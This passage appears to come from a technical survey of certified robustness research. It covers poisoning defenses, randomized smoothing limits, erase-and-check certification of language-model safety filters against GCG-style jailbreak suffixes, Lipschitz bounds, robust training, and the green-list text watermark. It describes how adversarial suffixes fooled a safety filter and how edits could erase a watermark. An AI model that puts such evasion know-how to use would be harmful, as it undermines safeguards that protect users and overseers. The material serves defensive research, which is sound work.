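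The division has to withstand tampering too. The software adds up a picture's pixel values, divides the total by k, and uses the remainder to choose the part. A picture's place thus depends on nothing but the picture itself, and an attacker who inserts or removes one picture changes only one part and at most one vote. The number of insertions and removals that provably cannot change the label of x is

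$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1_{c'<c}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 classifiers give 30 votes to "cat", 15 to "dog" and 5 to other classes. Half the lead, rounded down, is 7. Seven corrupted classifiers could at worst make the count 23 to 22. Altering an existing picture counts as a removal plus an insertion, so the same certificate covers only three altered pictures. The proof also requires that a given set of pictures always produces the same classifier, so the researchers sorted the pictures before training and fixed the random seeds.

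On MNIST, at least half of the test pictures had certificates against more than 500 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine, in a training set of 50,000, and on a set of German traffic signs it was 20. A certificate can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so covering 500 insertions requires at least 1,000 classifiers, each with about 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits. A network can learn to read digits from so few examples, but CIFAR-10 is much harder, which probably explains most of the gap between the two datasets.

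If the attacker can change only the labels, the training images can still be trusted, so Levine and Feizi's second version trains every classifier on all the images without labels, plus the labels from its own part of the training set. It certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. The best earlier method reached fewer than 200 on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10.

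*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarged the certificates by using each training picture in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of that limit, provided that their base classifiers learn from as little data as possible, so there may not be much more to gain. The certificates also cover backdoors triggered by a pattern that the attacker adds to a test picture, as long as the pattern has no effect unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

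### The dimension barrier

Maryland researchers also proved that smoothing has limits. The usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel value is an ℓ∞ limit, meaning that it applies to the largest single change. It belongs to a family of ℓp norms, in which a higher p gives more weight to the largest changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied how the largest certifiable radius depends on d, the number of values in a picture. For p above 2, it shrinks at least as fast as

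$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}$$

For the ℓ∞ norm, this is one over the square root of d. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 in the earlier example certifies changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. In a typical ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the same radius certifies only 0.4/255, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

The proof shows that changing the noise distribution won't prevent the decline seen with Gaussian noise, at least within a broad class of distributions that draw the noise for each value independently. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images stay recognizable under more noise, so σ can rise with resolution, which partly offsets the decline.

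The barrier is especially severe when the input is an entire training set. Levine and Feizi used it to explain the weakness of a rival poisoning defense that applied Gaussian smoothing to 13,007 MNIST digits. That defense's largest certificate covered a total distortion equal to two pixels across the whole set.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that partly avoids the problem by smoothing in a lower-dimensional space and then deriving an ℓ2 certificate for the full-size image.

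### Wrong labels with valid certificates

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and colleagues at Maryland exploited this with their "Shadow Attack", which makes large but hard-to-notice changes to an input so that a certified classifier gives the wrong label and issues a strong certificate for it.

The toy classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. The cat picture that scored 2 had a certificate. An attacker who shifts every number by 13 percent of its range, about four times the permitted amount, can push the score down to −2 and change the output to "dog". No permitted change to the new picture can raise its score above −1.04, so it has a valid certificate as strong as the original's.

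Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledged that their attack doesn't invalidate any certificates, but it matters to someone who receives a picture from an unknown source and treats a large certified radius as evidence that the label is right. Attackers can also use a model's own certificates to search for small adversarial changes, as *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) showed. Its attack found the smallest change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and the median change was more than 10 percent smaller.

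### Erase-and-check

After moving to Harvard, Aounon Kumar worked with Feizi and four Harvard colleagues on certificates for language models. Their paper, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), considers jailbreaks that add tokens to a harmful request, as GCG does. Their defense, *erase-and-check*, relies on a *safety filter*, a separate model that labels text harmful or safe.

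In the simplest version, the attacker may add tokens only at the end. The software runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each erasure, until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful. Suppose a harmful request has 15 tokens and the attacker appends 6. After six erasures, the filter receives exactly the original request, so the added tokens can't affect how it labels that version.

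Formally, for a harmful request P and any added sequence α of at most d tokens,

$$\Pr\big[\text{erase-and-check blocks } P+\alpha\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[\text{the filter flags } P\big]$$

The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, caught 92 percent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests they had held back for testing.

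Erase-and-check provides no guarantee for harmful requests that its filter misses in their plain form. With Llama 2 as the filter, that is 8 percent of them. DistilBERT's perfect score was measured on requests from the same collection as its training examples, and it might do worse on other kinds. The proof also assumes that the original request appears unchanged inside the longer prompt. The threat model excludes PAIR and other attacks that reword the request, and the paper leaves certificates against them to future work.

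Still, erase-and-check protects much better than the filter alone. When the team adapted GCG to attack DistilBERT directly, adding 20 tokens was enough to make it label every harmful prompt safe. Erase-and-check provably blocks all of those prompts if the filter catches the same requests without the added tokens.

Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if even one shortened version looks harmful, which gives much better certificates than a majority vote would. If most of the shortened versions had to look harmful, erasing up to 20 tokens could certify against at most 10 added tokens, and usually fewer, because a short request soon stops looking harmful as its own words are erased. One harmful-looking version is enough because the defense only has to keep harmful prompts from passing as safe. An attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

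### The cost of longer attacks

The single-alarm rule makes false alarms more likely, since every extra check is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure correctly labeled 97 percent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which averaged only about 14 tokens, so the rates might be worse for the long documents that people often paste into chatbots.

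The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the count for a 30-token prompt when the software erases up to six tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check | Growth with prompt length n and erase length d |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | d |
| In one block anywhere | 166 | n × d |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 | nᵈ |

With DistilBERT as the filter, checking a safe prompt for a single block of added tokens took at most 0.3 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds when the software erased up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. Those times are for the short safe prompts, and an attacker's longer prompt would take more. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the faster versions covered the additions attackers were using at the time. Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower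 than DistilBERT, and erasing more than 12 tokens with it in the single-block version badly reduced both accuracy and speed.

They also proposed faster variants without guarantees. One checks a random 30 percent of the shortened versions and caught more than 90 percent of attacked prompts. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the rest look most harmful, and caught more than 94 percent. But the attack software optimized its added tokens against the filter alone, so an attack designed for these variants might do better.

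### Later work on certified language models

Researchers have since objected to both the filter and the false alarms. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue that a second model adds computation and needs protection of its own. Their defense instead adds noise to the numerical vectors that represent the user's words and chooses each of the first 20 output tokens by vote. At one noise level, it reduced GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 94 to 9 percent. PAIR still succeeded 30 percent of the time against their strongest reported setting. These results are measured rather than certified.

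Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, list erase-and-check among the few defenses with a guarantee but say that it tends to refuse harmless requests. Their own method extends Penn's SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. It repairs each damaged copy, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the chatbot answers, and then takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The theorem behind the word "guaranteed" states that N copies produce a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy does so with probability

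$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}$$

With 10 copies and a target of 95 percent, α must be at least 0.89. But α depends on the attack, and the theorem doesn't show that it stays that high against untested attacks. Erase-and-check assumes nothing about the attack except its length and position.

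## Penn's theory of robust learning

Feizi's group at Maryland computed most of its certificates one input at a time. At Penn, Hassani, Pappas and their colleagues studied more general questions. They asked how strongly a whole network can react to a small change in its input, whether robustness must reduce accuracy, how training can limit that loss, and whether a classifier needs to withstand every small change or only most of them. Their results, published between 2019 and 2022, are mostly theorems, supported by experiments on small image datasets.

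### Bounding a network's sensitivity

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y$$

Knowing L gives certificates for every input at once, without the noisy copies that randomized smoothing needs. If the top class leads the runner-up by m points, no change to the input with ℓ2 norm below m/(√2 L) can alter the label. With a lead of 2, that radius is 1.41 if L is 1, but only 0.35 if L is 4. Overestimating L therefore makes the certified radius much smaller than it could be.

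Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large networks, and researchers look for upper bounds instead. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input. This bound can be far too high, because one layer may shrink the changes that the layer before it stretched.

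Suppose a network takes two numbers. Its first layer doubles the first number and halves the second. A ReLU activation then replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second layer halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer can at most double a change in its input, so multiplying the layers' norms gives a bound of 4 on the network's Lipschitz constant. But each number is doubled once and halved once, so the true constant is 1. With five such pairs of layers, the bound would be 1,024 and the true constant would still be 1.

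Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called LipSDP that analyzes the layers together. The activations are the hard part, so LipSDP replaces each one with a single fact about it. When the input to a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. The same holds for other common activations. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W⁰ and W¹, let Δx be a change in the input and Δz the resulting change in the hidden neurons' outputs. The method looks for a number t and non-negative multipliers λ such that, for all Δx and Δz,

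$$\|W^1\Delta z\|^2+2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i\big((W^0\Delta x)_i-\Delta z_i\big)\;\le\; t\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

The sum can't be negative for any change that the network can produce. Dropping it leaves the squared change in the output on the left, so L is at most √t. Finding the smallest t is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimization problem over matrices that standard software can solve to its global minimum. Deeper networks give a larger condition of the same type.

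In the example, multipliers of 0.25 and 4 give t = 1, so the bound is exact. This version, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier per neuron. The faster LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, and in the example its bound is about 2.1, still much better than 4. A third version added constraints for pairs of neurons but was too slow even for modestly large networks.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds on L than two earlier methods. Its bounds were also close to a simple lower limit on L, so they cannot be far above L itself. The results are shown in charts without exact figures, and the networks were small.

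The method's main weakness is that it slows down sharply as networks grow. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. For a network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4, but only after the team split the network into groups of five layers. They then multiplied the groups' bounds, which brings back some of the overestimate that LipSDP is meant to remove.

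Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, a later Penn team, reduced the computation LipSDP requires without losing accuracy. Their paper, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), showed that the large matrix condition is equivalent to a collection of smaller ones, which helps most with deep networks. LipSDP is still a standard reference, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out its theorem. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but even its faster successors handle large networks much less well than multiplying norms does.

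Fazlyab and colleagues also measured how robust training affects the constant. Both PGD training and a provable method by Wong and Kolter lowered it. Training networks to withstand larger changes lowered the constant further and also reduced accuracy.

### When robustness costs accuracy

That loss of accuracy could be a flaw in the training methods, or it could be unavoidable. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) settled the question for a simple model of data. Its two classes are round Gaussian clouds of points with standard deviation 1, centered at μ and −μ. A share π of all points belongs to the class centered at μ. An attacker may move any point by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

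Without an attacker, the best possible classifier compares x·μ with a threshold of q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π). The threshold is zero when the classes are equally common. Otherwise it moves toward the rarer class, because doubtful points more often belong to the common one. With an attacker, and with ε smaller than the length of μ, the best classifier is

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big)-q/2\Big)$$

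The attacker does best by pushing each point straight toward the boundary. This has the same effect as moving both centers closer together by ε. The clouds then overlap more, so more points are hard to classify and the threshold moves further toward the rare class.

One of the paper's examples has centers at +1 and −1, a rare class with 20 percent of the points, and ε = 0.5. The theorem's formulas give the following error rates.

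| Classifier | Threshold | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best with an attacker | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

No classifier can be best in both columns. The robust classifier's loss of accuracy falls on the rare class, where it mislabels 65 percent of points even without an attack, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary classifier. Always guessing the common class would give a 20 percent error rate with or without an attack, so the best robust classifier is barely better than ignoring the rare class.

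If the two classes are equally common, q is zero and the same classifier is best with or without an attack, so there is no tradeoff. In the example, an attack would still raise that classifier's error rate from 16 to 31 percent.

The theorem assumes that the classifier's designer already knows the distribution of the data, so more examples, more computation or a larger network would not remove the tradeoff. In a Gaussian distribution, among all regions with the same probability, a region with a flat boundary gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. The proof uses this property to show that a straight line does better than any curved boundary a deep network might draw.

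When three classes lie along a line, the best robust classifier can change abruptly as the middle class becomes rarer. The classifier assigns the middle class a strip between two boundaries. If the strip is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can push every point in it across one boundary or the other, so the strip classifies no point robustly and only takes space from the neighboring classes. The best strip is therefore either wider than 2ε or absent. When the middle class becomes rare enough, the optimum jumps from a wide strip to no strip, and the classifier stops predicting that class.

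Class imbalance can't fully explain the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on real images, because PGD training reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the Maryland experiments even though its ten classes are the same size. Photographs also don't follow round Gaussian distributions, and trained networks are far from the best possible classifiers. So the theorem proves that a tradeoff can be unavoidable, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable.

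### Capping the loss of accuracy

Engineers usually manage the tradeoff by training on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss. The weight has no direct meaning, so they have to find a good one by trial and error for each task. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, instead set a limit on the ordinary loss and looked for the most robust network within it:

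$$\min_\theta A(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad O(\theta)\le c$$

Here O is the average loss on unaltered pictures, A is the average loss when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture, and c is the cap. Training software can't easily enforce a cap directly, so the method passes to the *dual problem*, which replaces the cap with a price ν:

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\;\min_\theta\;\Big[A(\theta)+\nu\,\big(O(\theta)-c\big)\Big]$$

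The algorithm, DALE (for "dual adversarial learning"), is called *primal-dual* because it adjusts the network and the price in turn. It repeats three steps:

1. It alters each picture in the minibatch to raise the loss.
2. It updates the weights θ to lower the adversarial loss plus ν times the ordinary loss.
3. It raises ν if the ordinary loss is above the cap and lowers it if the loss is below, but never below zero.

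The size of the third step depends on the violation. With a cap of 0.8, an ordinary loss of 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, ν rises by 0.04. In one CIFAR-10 run, the ordinary loss started above the cap, so ν grew for several epochs until the network met the cap. Then ν fell, and training could be focused on robustness.

Swapping a constrained problem for its dual can change the answer. The difference between the two optimal values is the *duality gap*. It is zero for many convex problems, but training a neural network isn't convex. Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro, who both worked on DALE, had developed the theory for such cases in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). Applied to robustness, it gives a bound that holds with high probability:

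$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\;\le\; M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\,\max\big(\zeta_R(N),\,\zeta_N(N)\big)$$

P* is the lowest adversarial loss possible under the cap, and D̂* is the value of the dual computed from N training examples. The first term depends on how flexible the networks are. α is small if a single network can closely approximate a blend of any two others. M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the network's output. The two ζ terms are the errors from estimating the adversarial and ordinary losses on a finite sample, and they shrink as N grows. They matter more when ν̄, which measures how much meeting the cap raises the adversarial loss, is high.

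For a flexible network with plenty of data, the gap should therefore be close to zero. But the proof assumes that some network satisfies the cap by some margin, and that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of the adversarial loss. Robey and colleagues cite growing evidence, but no proof, that the second assumption holds for deep networks. The theorem also covers exact solutions of the dual, while gradient training finds approximate ones.

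The team's second theorem is about the first step, making the attacks. They proved that training can draw changes to each picture at random instead of searching for the worst one, provided each change's probability is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a cutoff. Finding the right cutoff for a deep network is impractical, so DALE simplifies the theorem's method by setting the cutoff to zero and drawing approximate samples, which it does by adding random noise to PGD-style steps.

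The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies. TRADES and MART are established methods that use a fixed weight.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under a 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, cap 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, cap 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, cap 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

Loosening the cap lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robustness, as intended. With a cap of 0.8, DALE beat all three other methods on both measures, though it led MART and TRADES by less than a point under attack.

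The evidence that updating the weight ν matters is weaker. Robey and colleagues concluded that DALE's results depend on it because robust accuracy never exceeded 49.5 percent when they fixed ν. But with ν fixed at 0.1, the network reached 86.4 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 49.5 percent under attack, both higher than DALE with a cap of 0.5. They listed no weights between zero and 0.1, which would have put more emphasis on robustness. DALE's main practical benefit may be that a cap is easier to choose than a weight. In his thesis, posted online in 2025, Robey claims more modestly that DALE performs similarly to the leading methods and sometimes better.

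Ribeiro has continued this work with Ignacio Boero and Ignacio Hounie in *AL-CoLe*, which applies the augmented Lagrangian to constrained learning. The augmented Lagrangian is a dual method with an extra penalty for violating the constraint. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) cites *AL-CoLe* and Ribeiro's earlier papers with Chamon.

BETA, a later project in Robey's thesis, changes the attacker's goal. A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label, so BETA gives the attacker and the training software different objectives, which makes training a non-zero-sum game. Robey reports that it eliminated *robust overfitting*, in which robustness on test pictures declines as training continues, but needed more computation. BETA can also test finished models, and on the top RobustBench models it took about a fifth as long as AutoAttack.

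### Robustness to most changes

DALE still trains against the most damaging changes it can find. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, asked whether a classifier could keep more of its accuracy if it had to withstand only most changes. They draw a change δ at random from everything the threat model permits, and count a picture as an error only if more than a fraction ρ of such changes produce the wrong label:

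$$\min_h\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\Pr_\delta\big(h(x+\delta)\ne y\big)>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces is true and zero otherwise. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must label at least 99 percent of the altered copies correctly.

Training needs a smoother quantity than a count of errors. For a general loss, the method uses the lowest level that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of changes. Suppose a picture has 100 equally likely changes. Ninety-seven give a loss of 0.1, and the others give losses of 1, 2 and 6. Adversarial training would use the largest loss, 6. With ρ = 0.05, the probabilistic loss is 0.1, because only 3 percent of the changes give a higher loss.

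This level is hard to minimize directly, so the team borrowed a substitute from finance, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). It is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes:

$$\text{CVaR}=\min_{a}\;\Big[a+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[\max(L(h(x+\delta),y)-a,\;0)\big]\Big]$$

In the example, the worst five losses are 6, 2, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their average is 1.84. CVaR is never lower than the probabilistic loss that the team cares about, so reducing CVaR also limits that loss. For each minibatch, the software draws random changes, takes a few steps to find the cutoff a, and then updates the weights to reduce the losses above it. Finding a is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst change to a picture. Robey and colleagues say their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

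They returned to the two Gaussian clouds to work out how much this kind of robustness reduces accuracy. For any ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input, but at ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. The difference arises because, in high dimensions, a random change hardly moves a point in any one direction. With 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, and an ℓ2 limit of ε, 99 percent of random changes move a point toward a flat boundary by less than about 0.04ε. Withstanding them is therefore about as hard as withstanding an attacker whose limit is 0.04ε.

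The team also proved that, for some learning problems, probabilistic robustness needs no more training examples than ordinary learning does, while adversarial robustness needs arbitrarily many. The proof doesn't establish that image classification is one of these problems.

On CIFAR-10 the method did very well by its own standard. The middle column gives the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly under at least 99 percent of random changes.

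| Training | Unaltered pictures | 99% of random changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary, with random changes | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy and led the next-best method in the middle column by 5.65 points (the paper's text gives the lead as more than six). Its lead was smaller on other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it led ordinary training with random changes by 1.8 points, and on MNIST it led PGD training by 0.2.

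The last column supports the obvious objection to the method. An attacker looks for changes that cause errors rather than picking them at random, and so will search for exactly the fraction that training ignored. Under the PGD attack, the probabilistically robust network labeled less than 1 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, slightly worse than a network with no robust training. On SVHN its accuracy was 3 percent, compared with 52 percent for DALE.

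The paper comes closest to an answer when it argues for discounting rare events. Robey and colleagues point out that control engineers and operations researchers have long designed systems to work with high probability, because preparing for a few extreme cases can make performance worse in all the others. They cite evidence that adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume, and argue that adversarial training overcompensates for them. This argument is good when the disturbances come from sensor noise or other unintentional causes. But an attacker will look for small regions full of errors, so their size is not a reason to discount them.

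The value of ρ is adjustable, and in the experiments, lowering it improved accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. A designer who expects attackers can therefore choose a very small ρ, but loses some of the accuracy the method was meant to preserve.

Robey later applied the same idea to a problem without an attacker, in work that forms another chapter of his thesis. The variation came from different environments, such as wildlife cameras in different places, instead of small changes to a picture. He trained models to keep their error low in most new environments, rather than on average or in the worst one. On wildlife photographs and a set of molecules, these models tended to do better in the hardest environments than models trained by three standard methods, including one designed for the worst case.

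## The green-list watermark for language models

A text watermark lets software recognize what a model wrote. Later researchers most often compare their designs with one from Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Their method nudges a model's word choices to create a pattern that software can later find by counting, without access to the model or the prompt.

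### Marking the text

Before writing each token, the software takes five steps:

1. It computes the model's logits as usual.
2. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns the token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
3. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
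5. It turns the logits into probabilities and samples the next token.

A green token k therefore has the probability

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i\in R}e^{\ell_i}+\sum_{i\in G}e^{\ell_i+\delta}}$$

where G and R are the two lists. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and only "large" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "large" rises from 50 to 88 percent. The lists change with the previous token, so "big" will be green elsewhere.

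Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a "hard" version that never picks a red token, which is easy to analyze but damages the text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if γ is 0.5, the hard rule would forbid it half the time. The "soft" version with δ avoids this. If "Obama" has a probability of 99 percent and is red, and half of the remaining 1 percent is green, δ = 2 lowers its probability only to 96 percent.

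### Counting green tokens

Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists from the text itself. People who don't know the lists should pick green tokens at the rate γ. The detector counts the green tokens, |s|_G, among all T tokens and computes how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number:

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

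One of the paper's examples has 36 tokens and a green share of 0.25, so a human writer would produce about 9 green tokens. The watermarked text has 28. The standard deviation is √6.75, or 2.6, so z is 19/2.6, about 7.3. The paper reports 7.4 and a probability of 6 in 100 trillion that such a result would occur by chance. That probability is based on a bell curve, which is inaccurate so far from the average. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5 in 100 billion, which is still negligible.

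The team flagged texts with z above 4. The false positive rate is 3 in 100,000 by the same bell-curve approximation. With the hard version and γ = 0.5, a watermarked text can reach the threshold with as few as 16 tokens.

### Why predictable text resists marking

The watermark only works where several next tokens are plausible. A person and a language model will continue "The quick brown fox" with the same words, so nobody can tell the two apart, and forcing a different word would spoil the sentence. Such text has low *entropy*, meaning that each token is easy to predict from the ones before it.

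Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this with *spike entropy*, which is low when one or a few tokens have most of the probability:

$$S(p)=\sum_k\frac{p_k}{1+m\,p_k},\qquad m=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta-1)}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}$$

They proved that the expected number of green tokens is at least

$$\frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}\;T\,S$$

where S is now the average spike entropy over the text. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the bound is 0.88 × T × S. If every token is certain in advance, S is 0.57 and the bound is 50 percent green, the same as in human writing. If all tokens in a large vocabulary are equally likely, S is almost 1 and the bound is 88 percent.

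The team tested the watermark by having OPT-1.3B, a small public model, continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem's lower bound was 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5, above the roughly 128 needed for z = 4. The detector caught 98.4 percent of the watermarked texts, including all of the 375 with the highest spike entropy. The texts it missed tended to be passages the model had memorized from human writing, or text in a fixed format such as lists of dates and times.

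The detector flagged none of the human-written texts in that run. The theoretical false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, which would produce an average of 0.015 false alarms in a sample of 500, so the run was too small to confirm it.

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but can distort the text more. The detection rate was 76.7 percent at δ = 1 and 99.6 percent at δ = 5. Beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most promising, reduced the loss of quality because it could find fluent sentences that also contained many green tokens.

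### Edits and repeated phrases

The paper's editing calculation uses the hard version with γ = 0.5, a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, and an attacker who knows the lists. Each change can add two red tokens, because the new token can be red itself and can also change the list for the token after it. At worst, 200 changes create 400 red tokens and leave 600 green ones:

$$z=\frac{2\,(600-500)}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 6.3$$

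The text is still far above the threshold. With the same number of changes, an attacker who doesn't know the lists would create only about 200 red tokens, which would leave z near 19.

The soft version is easier to erase. In the experiment, about 80 percent of its tokens were green. In a 1,000-token text with 800 green tokens, about 120 worst-case changes would bring z below 4, compared with 219 for the hard version. Paraphrasing software can change many more words than that, and the next section covers how well the watermark survives paraphrasing.

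A provider can keep the lists secret by adding a private key to the hash. But an observer who collects enough output could notice which tokens follow a given token unusually often. Hashing several previous tokens makes this much harder, since every combination has its own list. It also makes the mark more fragile, because changing one token changes the lists for several later ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested hashing two or three tokens with the basic method. They also designed a variant that can hash more tokens without making the mark more fragile.

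Repeated phrases can cause false alarms even if nobody tampers with the text. The z formula assumes that each token's color is independent of the others, but "Obama" always has the same color after "Barack". Suppose a person writes an article of 1,000 tokens that names Barack Obama 140 times, and "Obama" is green there. If half of the other 860 tokens are green, the total is 570, z is 4.4, and the detector wrongly flags the article. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this. The detector then counts 861 tokens, about 431 of them green, and z is close to zero. Skipping repeats can also improve detection, because repeated phrases are usually predictable and weaken the signal.

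### Penn's search for the best test

Counting green tokens is a natural test, but other watermarks allow many possible tests, and their designers had mostly chosen among them by intuition. In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) developed a general way to find the best test. Xiang Li, Huiyuan Wang, Qi Long and Weijie Su were at Penn, and Feng Ruan was at Northwestern University. The paper appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025.

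In principle, the best test compares how probable a text is with and without the watermark. That requires the model's probabilities for every token, which a detector usually can't compute because it doesn't have the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore use a *pivot*, a number computed from each token and the secret key. The pivot's distribution in human text is known, whatever the probabilities of the words. A token's color in the Maryland scheme has this property, because a human-written token is green with probability γ in any context.

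The detector converts each pivot Y into a score h(Y), adds up the scores of all n tokens, and flags the text if the sum reaches about

$$n\,\mathbb E_0[h(Y)]+\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n\operatorname{Var}_0[h(Y)]}$$

where α is the desired false positive rate and the subscript 0 refers to human text. If h is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, this is the Maryland z-test.

The share of watermarked texts that the detector misses falls roughly like e^(−nR), where n is the number of tokens and R measures the efficiency of the score. A text of 200 tokens would have about a 1.8 percent chance of escaping detection if R = 0.02, and about a 0.03 percent chance if R = 0.04. The best score has the largest R when the model's probabilities are least favorable to detection.

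That worst case needs a limit because a token that is certain in advance carries no signal, so R is zero if every token might be certain. Li and colleagues assumed that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ for some small Δ, at least at a known share of steps. In about 70 percent of nearly 5,000 steps recorded from ChatGPT-3.5, the most likely token had a probability of at most 99 percent. The other steps could carry almost no watermark signal.

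The team applied the framework to the *Gumbel-max* watermark, which Scott Aaronson designed and OpenAI implemented internally. A secret key gives each token w a pseudo-random number U_w between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

$$U_w^{\,1/P_w}$$

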